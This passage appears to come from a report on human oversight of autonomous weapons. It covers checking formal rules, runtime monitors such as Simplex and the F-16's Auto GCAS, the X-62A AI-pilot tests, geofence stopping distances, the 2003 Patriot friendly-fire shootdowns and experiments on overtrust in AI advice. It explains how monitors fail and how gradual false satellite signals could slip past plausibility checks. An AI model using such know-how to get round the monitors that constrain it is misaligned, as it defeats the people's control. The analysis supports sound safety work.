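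Hurley and colleagues suggest that a computer could also find examples by looking for tracks that only just satisfy a rule, since signal temporal logic can measure how narrowly a track does so. If the limit is 500 metres, one such track might be a flight that fires while passing the hospital at 501 metres. Seeing it on a map might remind an operator that the limit does not account for fragments.

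### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now describe a formula in fluent English. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a model to translate requirements into formulas and add a short explanation that links each part of the formula to the original words. The paper also discusses a program that draws the formula as a timeline. The aim is to let people without training judge whether the translation is right.

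Such explanations could expose a formula that doesn't match the request, but they help less when the request itself was wrong. Even a perfect explanation of the faulty flag rule would give the reader the same misleading sentence about being at the flag and being at home. Hurley and colleagues left out English versions because earlier research had found that such versions lead people to rely on the rough habits of everyday language instead of logic.

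*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) automates the comparison. It uses one prompt to have a model translate the formula back into English, and another to have a model score the match with the original instruction from 0 to 100 on four points, including logical structure and time limits. This could catch many slips with little human effort. But Prasad and colleagues object to using one model to check another, because it cannot reveal a badly stated requirement or a misconception that both models share.

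People's approval of an explanation doesn't show that it works. Participants in the 2023 experiment liked the text version, but it didn't make them more accurate. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students with programming experience rated how well machine-written specifications captured what a program was meant to do, and they liked those from the new method. A test with planted faults, like the one the Dutch procedure still needs, would show whether explanations help.

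### From grid games to trained operators

Siu and colleagues say they are not trying to predict how people would perform with real robots. Several differences suggest that military operators would do better than the study's participants, who were new to the game. Operators would see the same kinds of rules repeatedly, know the equipment, and understand why each limit exists. They would also have colleagues to ask and a stronger incentive to avoid mistakes than the participants' 67-cent bonus.

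Some evidence suggests that a good interface helps too. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic used a program to read and write formal queries about how a simulated car behaves in traffic. They did well, although some ignored the constraints in a query or confused "behind" with "in front of". Their task was easier than validating a rule such as "stay 500 metres away", which requires a person to understand the rule and also think of everything a weapon might do while obeying it.

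Other differences suggest that operators of real weapons would do worse. The opponents in both games stood still, the rules fitted into a paragraph, and winning had an exact definition. A weapon's rules would be longer, and the people and vehicles around it would move. Engineers would also usually have checked the rules before operators received them, so nearly all the rules would be valid. After months of approving valid rules, operators could become even more inclined to approve the next one, although neither experiment tested this.

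A short course in formal logic is unlikely to solve the problem. Earlier research that Siu and colleagues review found that years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did, and few drone operators will have that much experience.

Winning the games was defined exactly, so a computer could check, without human judgement, whether a rule guaranteed a win. Hurley and colleagues chose such a simple goal because they needed to know the right answers. If an army can state its aim this precisely, specialists should prove that the rules achieve it. The operator's judgement matters for the parts of the aim that nobody has written down, such as sparing a school that took in the hospital's patients last week.

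For those parts, a track on a map is much better to show an operator than a formula. The reviewer in the Dutch drone study also looks at tracks on a map, but here the operator would see tracks a weapon could fly under its rules, before it flies any of them. Arkin's responsibility advisor could similarly show each obligation next to a picture of an attack it would permit.

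## Automatic monitors that enforce limits during flight

An operator can approve a rule before launch, but the weapon still has to keep it in flight, and specialists usually can't prove that a learned controller will. Runtime assurance is a partial way round this problem. Engineers leave the complex controller as it is and put a small monitor between it and the parts that move the aircraft. The controller can be a neural network or a human pilot, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain, because the monitor deals only with the commands that come out. In a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, each command goes through four steps:

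1. The controller proposes an action, such as accelerating north.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would put the aircraft a moment later.
3. It works out whether a simple backup manoeuvre, such as braking, could still keep the aircraft within its limit from there.
4. If so, the proposed action goes ahead unchanged. If not, the backup takes over.

The third step is needed because an aircraft can be within its limit but already certain to break it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the states from which the backup can always keep the system safe, and the monitor has to act before the aircraft leaves that region. Arkin's ethical governor also checks proposed actions before they are carried out, but it can just refuse to fire, whereas an aircraft's monitor needs a backup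 because the aircraft has to keep flying.

Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, which are much simpler than the controller, and they don't have to repeat this work when the controller changes. A weapon could get new controller software without losing the guarantee, provided that the monitor, its sensors and the way the aircraft flies stay the same. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which engineers don't have to prove the backup safe in advance. The monitor checks the backup's plans during operation, so the backup can be a neural network too. The guarantee still depends on the monitor's model of how the aircraft flies. If the aircraft turns more slowly than the model predicts, the monitor will act too late.

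### Pulling fighters away from the ground

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The aircraft then automatically rolled level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

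The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, in 2014. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an official Air Force article, the system uses the jet's satellite position and altitude to predict its path, and compares that path with an onboard terrain map. It first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright, climbs at 5 g and returns control. According to the requirements listed by Hobbs and colleagues, the system predicts the path the jet would take during the recovery, and waits until that path, plus a buffer, would touch the ground before it acts.

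Before the system entered service, the Air Force Research Laboratory flew 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and, according to Shapiro, no failures. This is strong evidence of reliability, but it doesn't rule out a failure rate of about one in 560. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98%, which presumably measures something else.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. The laboratory helped develop the system, and a count of saves leaves out any crashes it failed to prevent. But the 2016 save is hard to attribute to anything else, since the pilot was unconscious. The potential benefit is also large, as *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground.

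Pilots can see on the head-up display when the system takes over and when it returns control. They can interrupt a recovery, start one themselves, or switch the whole system off. They can also choose a setting for low flying that has smaller buffers and gives less protection. The F-16 version has only one recovery manoeuvre, which matches what pilots learn to do themselves. Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity and the off switch helped pilots to trust the system.

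Shapiro describes how the instructor, who was outside the cockpit, at first didn't know whether the system or the student had saved the jet, and found out only from the display recording. An operator watching a distant weapon turn away from a boundary would likewise not know whether the monitor or the weapon's controller had turned it. The difference matters because a controller that the monitor keeps overriding is probably faulty. The requirements for Auto GCAS include recording every automatic recovery. An operator could read a similar record after a weapon's flight and count the interventions without looking at any code.

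### AI pilots in the X-62A

Auto GCAS usually monitors a human pilot's flying. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency, used to test AI pilots. Four organisations supplied the algorithms, according to DARPA (2023). In 2023 the aircraft flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Two people in the cockpit watched the systems and switched between AI pilots, but never had to take over. Edwards Air Force Base adds that these safety pilots could disengage the AI independently. The team also wrote safety algorithms for the AI and had fail-safes in place, according to Breaking Defense (2024), and DARPA claimed in a video that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

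This record shows that a well-staffed team could test learned controllers in a dangerous setting without an accident, but it is weaker evidence about any one controller. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, according to The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024), so no single version flew them all. Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without a rescue would be too few to rule out an AI that needs rescuing on one flight in eight. The pilots never used their switch, but that doesn't show how often the automatic protections stepped in.

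The safety pilots did not need to understand the neural networks. They watched the aircraft's behaviour themselves, independently of its sensors, and judged it by standards they already knew. Nobody will be on board a one-way weapon or the Air Force's planned Collaborative Combat Aircraft to do this. The tests are meant to inform the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, through which the Air Force expects to field more than a thousand aircraft within a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

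### How far before a boundary the monitor must act

A geofence is a boundary on a map that an aircraft must not cross. Suppose a quadcopter flies straight at one at 20 metres per second. It can brake at 4 m/s², and half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. For a speed *v*, a delay *t* and a braking rate *a*, the distance it needs is

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres.

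The monitor must therefore act at least 60 metres before the boundary. Because the speed is squared, the distance grows quickly:

| Speed | Travelled during the delay | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 12.5 m | 17.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 50 m | 60 m |
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 112.5 m | 127.5 m |

These distances include no safety margin. If a heavy payload cuts the braking to 3.5 m/s², a drone at 20 metres per second needs about 67 metres to stop and ends up 7 metres over the line. If its navigation can be wrong by 15 metres, the monitor has to act at 75 metres instead of 60. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so it has to turn. If it can accelerate sideways at the same 4 m/s², it flies a circle with a radius of *v*² / *a* = 100 metres, and needs 110 metres including the delay.

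### Testing the geofence without reading code

An operator can test such a monitor with a practice version of the weapon that carries no explosive:

1. Set a practice boundary across an empty field, with plenty of open ground behind it, and mark the line with posts.
2. Order the drone to fly straight across at 20 metres per second. The controller must really try to cross, or the test shows only that the controller behaved well.
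3. Film the flight from the side against the posts, so that the measurement does not depend on the drone's own navigation.
4. Repeat the run at 10 and 30 metres per second, with a tailwind and with the heaviest payload.
5. Fly alongside the boundary, 30 metres inside it, to see whether the monitor interferes when nothing is wrong.
6. Disconnect the satellite receiver in flight and see what the monitor does.

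Operators should test the monitor at several speeds, because a badly designed one might always brake 60 metres from the line. It would pass at 10 and 20 metres per second, but at 30 the drone would stop 67.5 metres beyond the line. The operator needs an engineer to supply the formula, but can then measure the result with a tape.

The test covers only the conditions that somebody tried. For example, a fault that appears where two boundaries meet at a sharp corner would go unnoticed unless the operator flew into such a corner. The result also applies only to the tested version of the monitor and to aircraft that brake as well as the one tested.

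### Which limits a monitor can decide

A monitor can check only what has happened so far, so the wording of a limit determines what the monitor can decide. A weapon breaks the limit "never enter the zone" the moment it enters. Computer scientists call such a limit a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up within a finite stretch of the record. The monitor can report a breach immediately, but it can confirm full compliance only when the flight is over.

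A drone's return would confirm the statement "the drone will eventually return", but no length of absence can refute it, because the drone might still come back later. A deadline solves this. If the rule is "back within 30 minutes", a drone that is still absent after 30 minutes has broken it.

If a drone must be home by minute 30, a monitor that checks only at minute 30 is too late to enforce the rule. If the drone is 12 kilometres from home and flies at 20 metres per second, it needs 10 minutes to return, so the monitor has to turn it round by minute 20. In practice, the engineers would rewrite the rule as "never be further from home than the drone can fly in the remaining time", which the monitor can check continuously.

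"Attacked only combatants" is difficult to check for another reason. The attack happens at a definite moment, but the sensors may not show whether the target is a combatant. A camera may show a man with a rifle without showing whether he is a soldier or a farmer guarding his sheep, or whether he has just surrendered. Engineers could have the monitor check the recognition software's confidence score instead, but the monitor would then depend on the software it was supposed to check.

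When the monitor lacks the facts it needs, it should report "unknown", as a debrief report should when the log has a gap. Someone has to decide before launch what the weapon does in that case, and for an attack on people the cautious choice is to hold fire.

### Two designs from 2026

Two recent papers propose monitors for harder settings. Both are preprints without peer review, so they are best read as designs.

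*Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) describes a runtime verifier for small satellites that are out of contact for most of each orbit. It is unrelated to the Glass Box method in the Dutch drone study. When an onboard AI proposes a task, the verifier tests it against six conditions, such as a battery charge of at least 20%. It then approves the task, blocks it, or flags it, replacing it with a safe default and notifying the ground. The paper also uses deadlines of the kind described above, such as requiring the satellite to report any flagged anomaly within two orbits.

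Barma and colleagues say they have only simulated the system. The verifier also uses the same estimates of power and position as the AI it checks. Their worked example contains an error that a non-expert could find by checking the times. The satellite is three minutes from entering the Earth's shadow, and the AI proposes to analyse images for wildfires. This would leave the satellite 0.02 watts short of power, so the verifier flags the task and postpones it by six minutes to a sunny period "post-eclipse". But six minutes later the satellite would be three minutes into the shadow, which usually lasts about half an hour at that height. The verifier would presumably flag the task again, so the battery might be safe, but the mistake shows that a monitor's fallback needs as much checking as its limits.

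*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that turns legal documents into rules for machines, and applies it to military orders. A planner writes a mission plan in the usual format and pairs paragraphs of the order with fixed rules that state a condition, what the machine may or may not do, and whom it must notify. The system records the officer who approves the plan as the person who set its scope. The same approach would cover rules of engagement, the orders that define when the military may use force.

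One example is a fictional rescue drone in mountains such as the Alps. Dedicated hardware on board checks each manoeuvre against four clauses and blocks any that violates them, even without a radio link. The drone's authority to carry out the mission expires at limits set in the plan. When the link returns, the drone sends back its record and can receive any order to stop.

This design helps operators most by placing each rule next to a paragraph they can read and the name of the officer who approved it. Somebody still has to show that the rule means the same as the paragraph, and the MIT Lincoln Laboratory experiments suggest that most officers would struggle to check this by reading. Blycha and colleagues would have the hardware block any attack outside the rules of engagement, though they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Blocking an attack outside the permitted area is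 the same problem as enforcing a geofence, but to block an attack on a civilian, the hardware would need facts that the camera may not provide.

Runtime assurance also has to provide a backup when it blocks a manoeuvre. A quadcopter can hover if the hardware stops it from going forward, but a fixed-wing drone needs another manoeuvre straight away. The clauses would therefore have to specify the backup, and somebody would have to test it.

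### When the monitor and the weapon share a sensor

If the monitor gets its position from the weapon's own navigation, one fault can give both the monitor and the weapon the wrong position. A wrong signal about which way is up could make Auto GCAS roll a jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore had other parts of the aircraft check for failures and pass the result to Auto GCAS, which stays inactive if a system it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues also describe "reasonableness checks", in which software rejects values outside a plausible range.

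Such checks catch crude failures, like a position that jumps two kilometres in a second, but an enemy can stay below the threshold by shifting the position gradually. False satellite signals that shift the computed position by one metre per second would move it 300 metres in five minutes, and each reading would look plausible. A second sensor that works differently, such as a camera that compares the ground with stored images, would make this deception much harder, though the camera could itself fail over snow or in fog.

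Auto GCAS can switch itself off after a fault because a pilot can still avoid the ground. An autonomous weapon with no link has nobody to take over, so switching off its monitor would remove the limit. The safer default is to end the mission, for example by landing or by coming down in a place chosen beforehand. But the enemy could then stop the weapon by jamming its navigation, so commanders will be tempted to let it carry on. An operator should know before launch whether the weapon will end its mission or carry on.

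### False alarms

Operators may switch off a monitor that acts too often. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The Air Force therefore made doing no harm the system's first requirement, not interfering the second, and preventing collisions the third.

To find out when an automatic recovery would interfere with the pilot, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at different angles and speeds and pull up when they felt they had to. The researchers decided from the results that a recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system rarely interferes.

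A weapon's monitor may need a different balance between false alarms and missed violations. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with lift doors, whose designers accept many false alarms because failing to detect a person is worse than a short delay. The same reasoning suggests a cautious monitor around a hospital. But suppose a force flies 1,000 missions, and on two of them the weapon would enter the hospital zone if nothing stopped it. A monitor that catches both and wrongly intervenes on 1% of the others produces about ten false alarms, so only two of its roughly twelve interventions are justified. Operators who see this record may push for a looser limit, even though the monitor prevented two attacks on a hospital. If the weapon is defending people, each false alarm could also lead to deaths.

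### Who may change the limits

F-16 pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and they bear most of the risk if they do. Turning off a weapon's geofence mainly endangers people on the other side of the boundary, who have no say in the decision. The off switch that made pilots trust Auto GCAS is therefore a poor model for a geofence. Arkin's rule for the ethical governor fits better, because it lets one person stop an attack but requires two to permit one that the governor forbids.

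Even tightening a limit during flight can cause a violation. If a drone flying at 20 metres per second needs 60 metres to stop, and an operator moves the boundary to 40 metres in front of it, the drone will cross the boundary whatever the monitor does. The software should warn the operator that the drone can't stop in time. The log should record the time of the change, or a reviewer may later blame the drone for the crossing.

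Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that has separate monitors and, like a human pilot, deals with the most critical danger first. If the aircraft is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence, the system may cross the geofence to avoid the ground. That order makes sense for a test aircraft with people on board, but it may be better for an armed drone next to a hospital to crash in an empty field than to fly over the wards. A programmer should not choose the order alone. The commander can set it in plain language before launch, and an operator can test it by flying a practice drone low towards a marked line.

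## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A geofence monitor needs only a position and a map, but an air defence system has to identify objects in the sky. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot system misidentified two friendly aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. The crews could stop an attack, but while they saw the result of each classification on a screen, they did not see the rules that produced it.

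### How a battery classifies a track

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a control station for the crew. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system, much of it as an Army psychologist. He describes an engagement roughly as follows:

1. The radar detects an object, and the computer records its movement as a track.
2. The computer classifies the track, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and displays it to the crew.
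3. The crew considers information from outside the battery and applies the rules of engagement.
4. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.
5. After launch, an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

In automatic mode, a Patriot is an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop. Its engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are much more likely. Hawley mainly objects that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence the computer's decisions.

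When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles came in too fast for people to direct each step. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that Patriot also engaged ballistic missiles automatically in 2003, while operators monitored it. The paper attributes the attacks on friendly aircraft to misclassified tracks.

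The computer also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a radio signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies with a code. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted code called Mode 4. A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but getting no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment may have failed.

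### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar transmissions.

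The battery interrogated the track and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. They launched a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The criteria in the Patriot computer were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

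The computer had already used the lack of an IFF response in its classification, so the missing reply was not a separate piece of evidence. Asking again would help only if a temporary glitch had caused the earlier silence. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any interrogation during its mission, and judged a power failure in its IFF equipment the most likely reason. The cockpit might not have displayed such a failure. A ground check before the flight had found nothing wrong, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times.

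The battery also had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely, although a power failure that disabled the aircraft's whole IFF system would also have prevented a Mode 1 reply.

The inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning without full links to its headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to contact their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery.

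The inquiry's summary does not state which firing mode the battery was in. It says the crew launched the missile, but Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. So it is unclear whether the crew approved a wrong classification or failed to veto one.

### The F-16 that fired back

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot attacked the battery. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) says the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile and nobody was hurt. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes the target more narrowly as a radar.

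In this case, a pilot outside the Patriot battery had to judge its behaviour. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, reports in a single sentence that the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile system. Its public summary doesn't explain why the radar locked on, what either side's displays showed, or how long the pilot had to decide. The Patriot crew did not fire, and it is unclear whether they were about to or even knew that their radar had alarmed a friendly pilot.

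### The Navy F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby, so the computer could select a target but not fire at it.

About a week after the F-16 incident, the system falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile. Investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

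According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare the batteries. In semi-automatic mode, they would then have waited for someone to authorise a launch. But they were in automatic mode, and only standby was preventing a launch, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker near the target. While searching for a ballistic missile, it found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft, since they had fired at a ballistic missile track.

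Hawley gives no decision time for this incident, but notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask the Air Force for permission. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, arguing that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls the board's argument hindsight bias. The interceptor could be aborted, but only if somebody recognised in the short time available that the track was false.

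### What the crews could have detected

Suppose a rule labels a track as an anti-radiation missile if it is descending, is heading for the battery, flies faster than 200 metres per second and does not answer IFF. A returning friendly fighter with broken IFF meets all four conditions if it descends towards the battery at 230 metres per second. If the enemy's anti-radiation missiles all fly at 600 metres per second or more, raising the speed threshold to 500 would exclude the fighter but still include the missiles.

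For a real missile, both versions of the rule produce the same symbol. A crew that has seen only correct alarms can't tell which version the computer uses. The computer could apply the faulty version perfectly, so the rule would pass verification but fail validation.

The table draws on the British inquiry to list what the Tornado crew would have needed to know. The right-hand column is partly inference, because the inquiry didn't ask the question in this form.

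| What the crew needed to know | Could they find out at their station? |
|---|---|
| The criteria covered missiles from all over the world | No, unless somebody had told them |
| A normal descent to the Kuwaiti base could meet the criteria | No, unless somebody had compared the flight procedures with the criteria |
| The Tornado's IFF had failed | No, and the Tornado's own crew didn't know either |
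| The battery had no Mode 1 codes | Probably |
| Other units might know of a friendly aircraft there | Only by radio through another battery, within a minute |
| The track would soon stop looking like a missile | Only by waiting |

The inquiry concluded that the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But if the symbol had been correct, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew, and they could not tell from the screen whether it was.

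In the F/A-18 shootdown, the danger was easier to discover. The crews presumably knew or could check which mode their batteries were in, so the director might have needed to ask only one question. A non-expert could also have learned on a simulator, without seeing any code, that readying a launcher in automatic mode makes it fire. The false track was harder to spot, because the director would have needed another sensor that covered the same area and showed nothing there.

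Hawley argues that operators of highly automated weapons must understand how the control algorithms lead to the system's actions. This conflicts with the Dutch researchers' view that users can monitor a system from the outside. The Tornado shootdown suggests a position between the two. The Patriot crew didn't need to read the classification software, but they needed someone who had read it to warn them that a friendly aircraft flying home with broken IFF could look like a missile.

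### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The crews had little chance of learning this from experience. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and some 60 Patriot batteries in the 30 days of major combat. If every battery had observed every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. An error rate of one in a million would still produce two or three mistakes across all the batteries, but a crew could go the whole war without seeing one.

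An unanswered IFF signal was weak evidence of an enemy missile because friendly flights were far more common. Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in those 30 days, and there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each one. If IFF had failed on 1% of flights, 410 friendly flights would not have answered, about 46 for every enemy missile. The 1% is hypothetical, but the Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly" and had already done so in many training exercises.

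A high proportion of Patriot engagements were mistakes. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. Ding gives three out of 12, or 25%, but this includes the F-16, at which no Patriot fired. Nine of the 11 engagements were against real ballistic missiles, and one was against the false track that led to the F/A-18 shootdown. The Tornado was therefore the only target that a Patriot engaged as an anti-radiation missile, so the criteria for that type were wrong the one time a crew acted on them.

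### Weighing the explanations

Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause. Some causes matter more than others, though, and some apply to only one of the shootdowns.

Failed IFF has the clearest link to the Tornado shootdown, because the inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification and the launch. Ding calls IFF problems central to the friendly-fire incidents as a whole. That doesn't fit Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown well, since a false track has no aircraft behind it to reply.

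Broad criteria mattered just as much in the Tornado shootdown. With narrower criteria, the Patriot crew might never have seen the missile symbol, even though the aircraft's IFF was broken. But narrower criteria would also have made the system more likely to miss a real missile that the people who wrote them hadn't expected. Weighing those risks requires intelligence about the enemy's weapons, so it was never the crew's job.

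Poor links to other units contributed to the Tornado's loss, because a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft. The Defense Science Board described a Patriot battery as "very much alone". In the F/A-18 shootdown, however, the link between the battalion and its batteries worked well enough to carry the fatal order. Comparing the track with data from other radars might have helped in that case, but the Board found that American air defence systems were a long way from being able to do this routinely.

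Trust and training are relevant to both shootdowns. The British inquiry found that the US Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) report in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, complained of "absolute trust in automation" among operators. He also described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

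This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists have since studied in experiments. But trusting the computer was also Army policy. An operator who hesitated would have gone against their training, with nothing on the screen to justify it.

The inquiries seem to disagree about how good that training was. The British inquiry described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, while the US Army's board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Both can be true if the crews met the Army's standard and the standard was too low. The Army's board criticised "rote drills", and the British inquiry found that the training covered generic threats instead of Iraqi ones and didn't focus on spotting false alarms. Better training would probably have helped more with the F/A-18, where the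 missing fact was the firing mode, than with the Tornado, where nobody at the station knew the important facts.

Ding points to an earlier cause, how the Pentagon buys software. Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, did not have users test the system until development was nearly complete, when it was too late to change the basic design. This helps explain why known problems remained when the war began.

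In an earlier Patriot failure, in 1991, an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia because a timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran, until the system could no longer track the missile precisely. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. A crew could hardly have detected the error from the console, but anyone could have followed an instruction to restart the computer regularly.

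### What changed afterwards

After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and they did not fire again in that war. The restriction ended the danger to friendly aircraft, but Hawley says it effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a real ballistic missile often arrives before permission does. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

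The British changes dealt with the silent IFF failure. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. With such a warning, a Tornado's crew could use the existing procedure for returning without IFF, but a Patriot crew would still see only a track that gave no IFF reply.

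The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving Patriot operators more control. It also wanted training with confusing scenarios that contained surprises. Hawley and colleagues warned in 2006 that adding the accidents of 2003 to the exercises wouldn't be enough, because the next surprise would be different. They cited estimates that becoming an expert at a complex task takes 5,000 to 10,000 hours of practice, or at least two years of full-time work.

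According to Hawley, the Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught trainees how to question a classification. It also increased oversight of firing decisions and accepted that the system can be wrong. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and crews still moved on before they became truly proficient.

Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still happened when the Army tested software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced something new. He had warned the Army about automatic mode as early as 1992 and later advised it on the remedies, so he isn't a neutral judge of them. He also gives no figures, and the error rate could have fallen substantially without reaching zero. But his observation fits the warning from 2006, since crews who had practised the known accidents still had trouble with unfamiliar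 ones.

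## Experiments on overruling a machine's target identification

Automation bias, which the Patriot crews' training encouraged, can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (errors of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (errors of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

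Algorithm aversion can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Operators therefore need to be able to tell when the machine is right and when it is wrong, because always doubting it isn't safe either.

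### Following a robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people give up their own judgement. They ran one experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and another with 423 people online. Participants played a drone operator for 12 rounds, each of which went as follows:

1. Eight greyscale images flashed up for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies.
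2. One image came back without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, and how confident they were.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed. It had introduced itself as fallible, but participants didn't know that its answers were random.
4. The participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and never told them during the task which answers were right.

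| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final identifications that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online group's final accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. When there are only two possible answers, someone whose first answer is right 65% of the time will be right in only 35% of the cases where they switch because a random adviser disagrees. The robot's appearance made little difference. People deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of cases and to a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box in 65.1%.

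Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. They suggest that participants could have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed half the time, but this would have been hard to notice. Suppose a participant is right 65% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they should disagree in

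0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 41%

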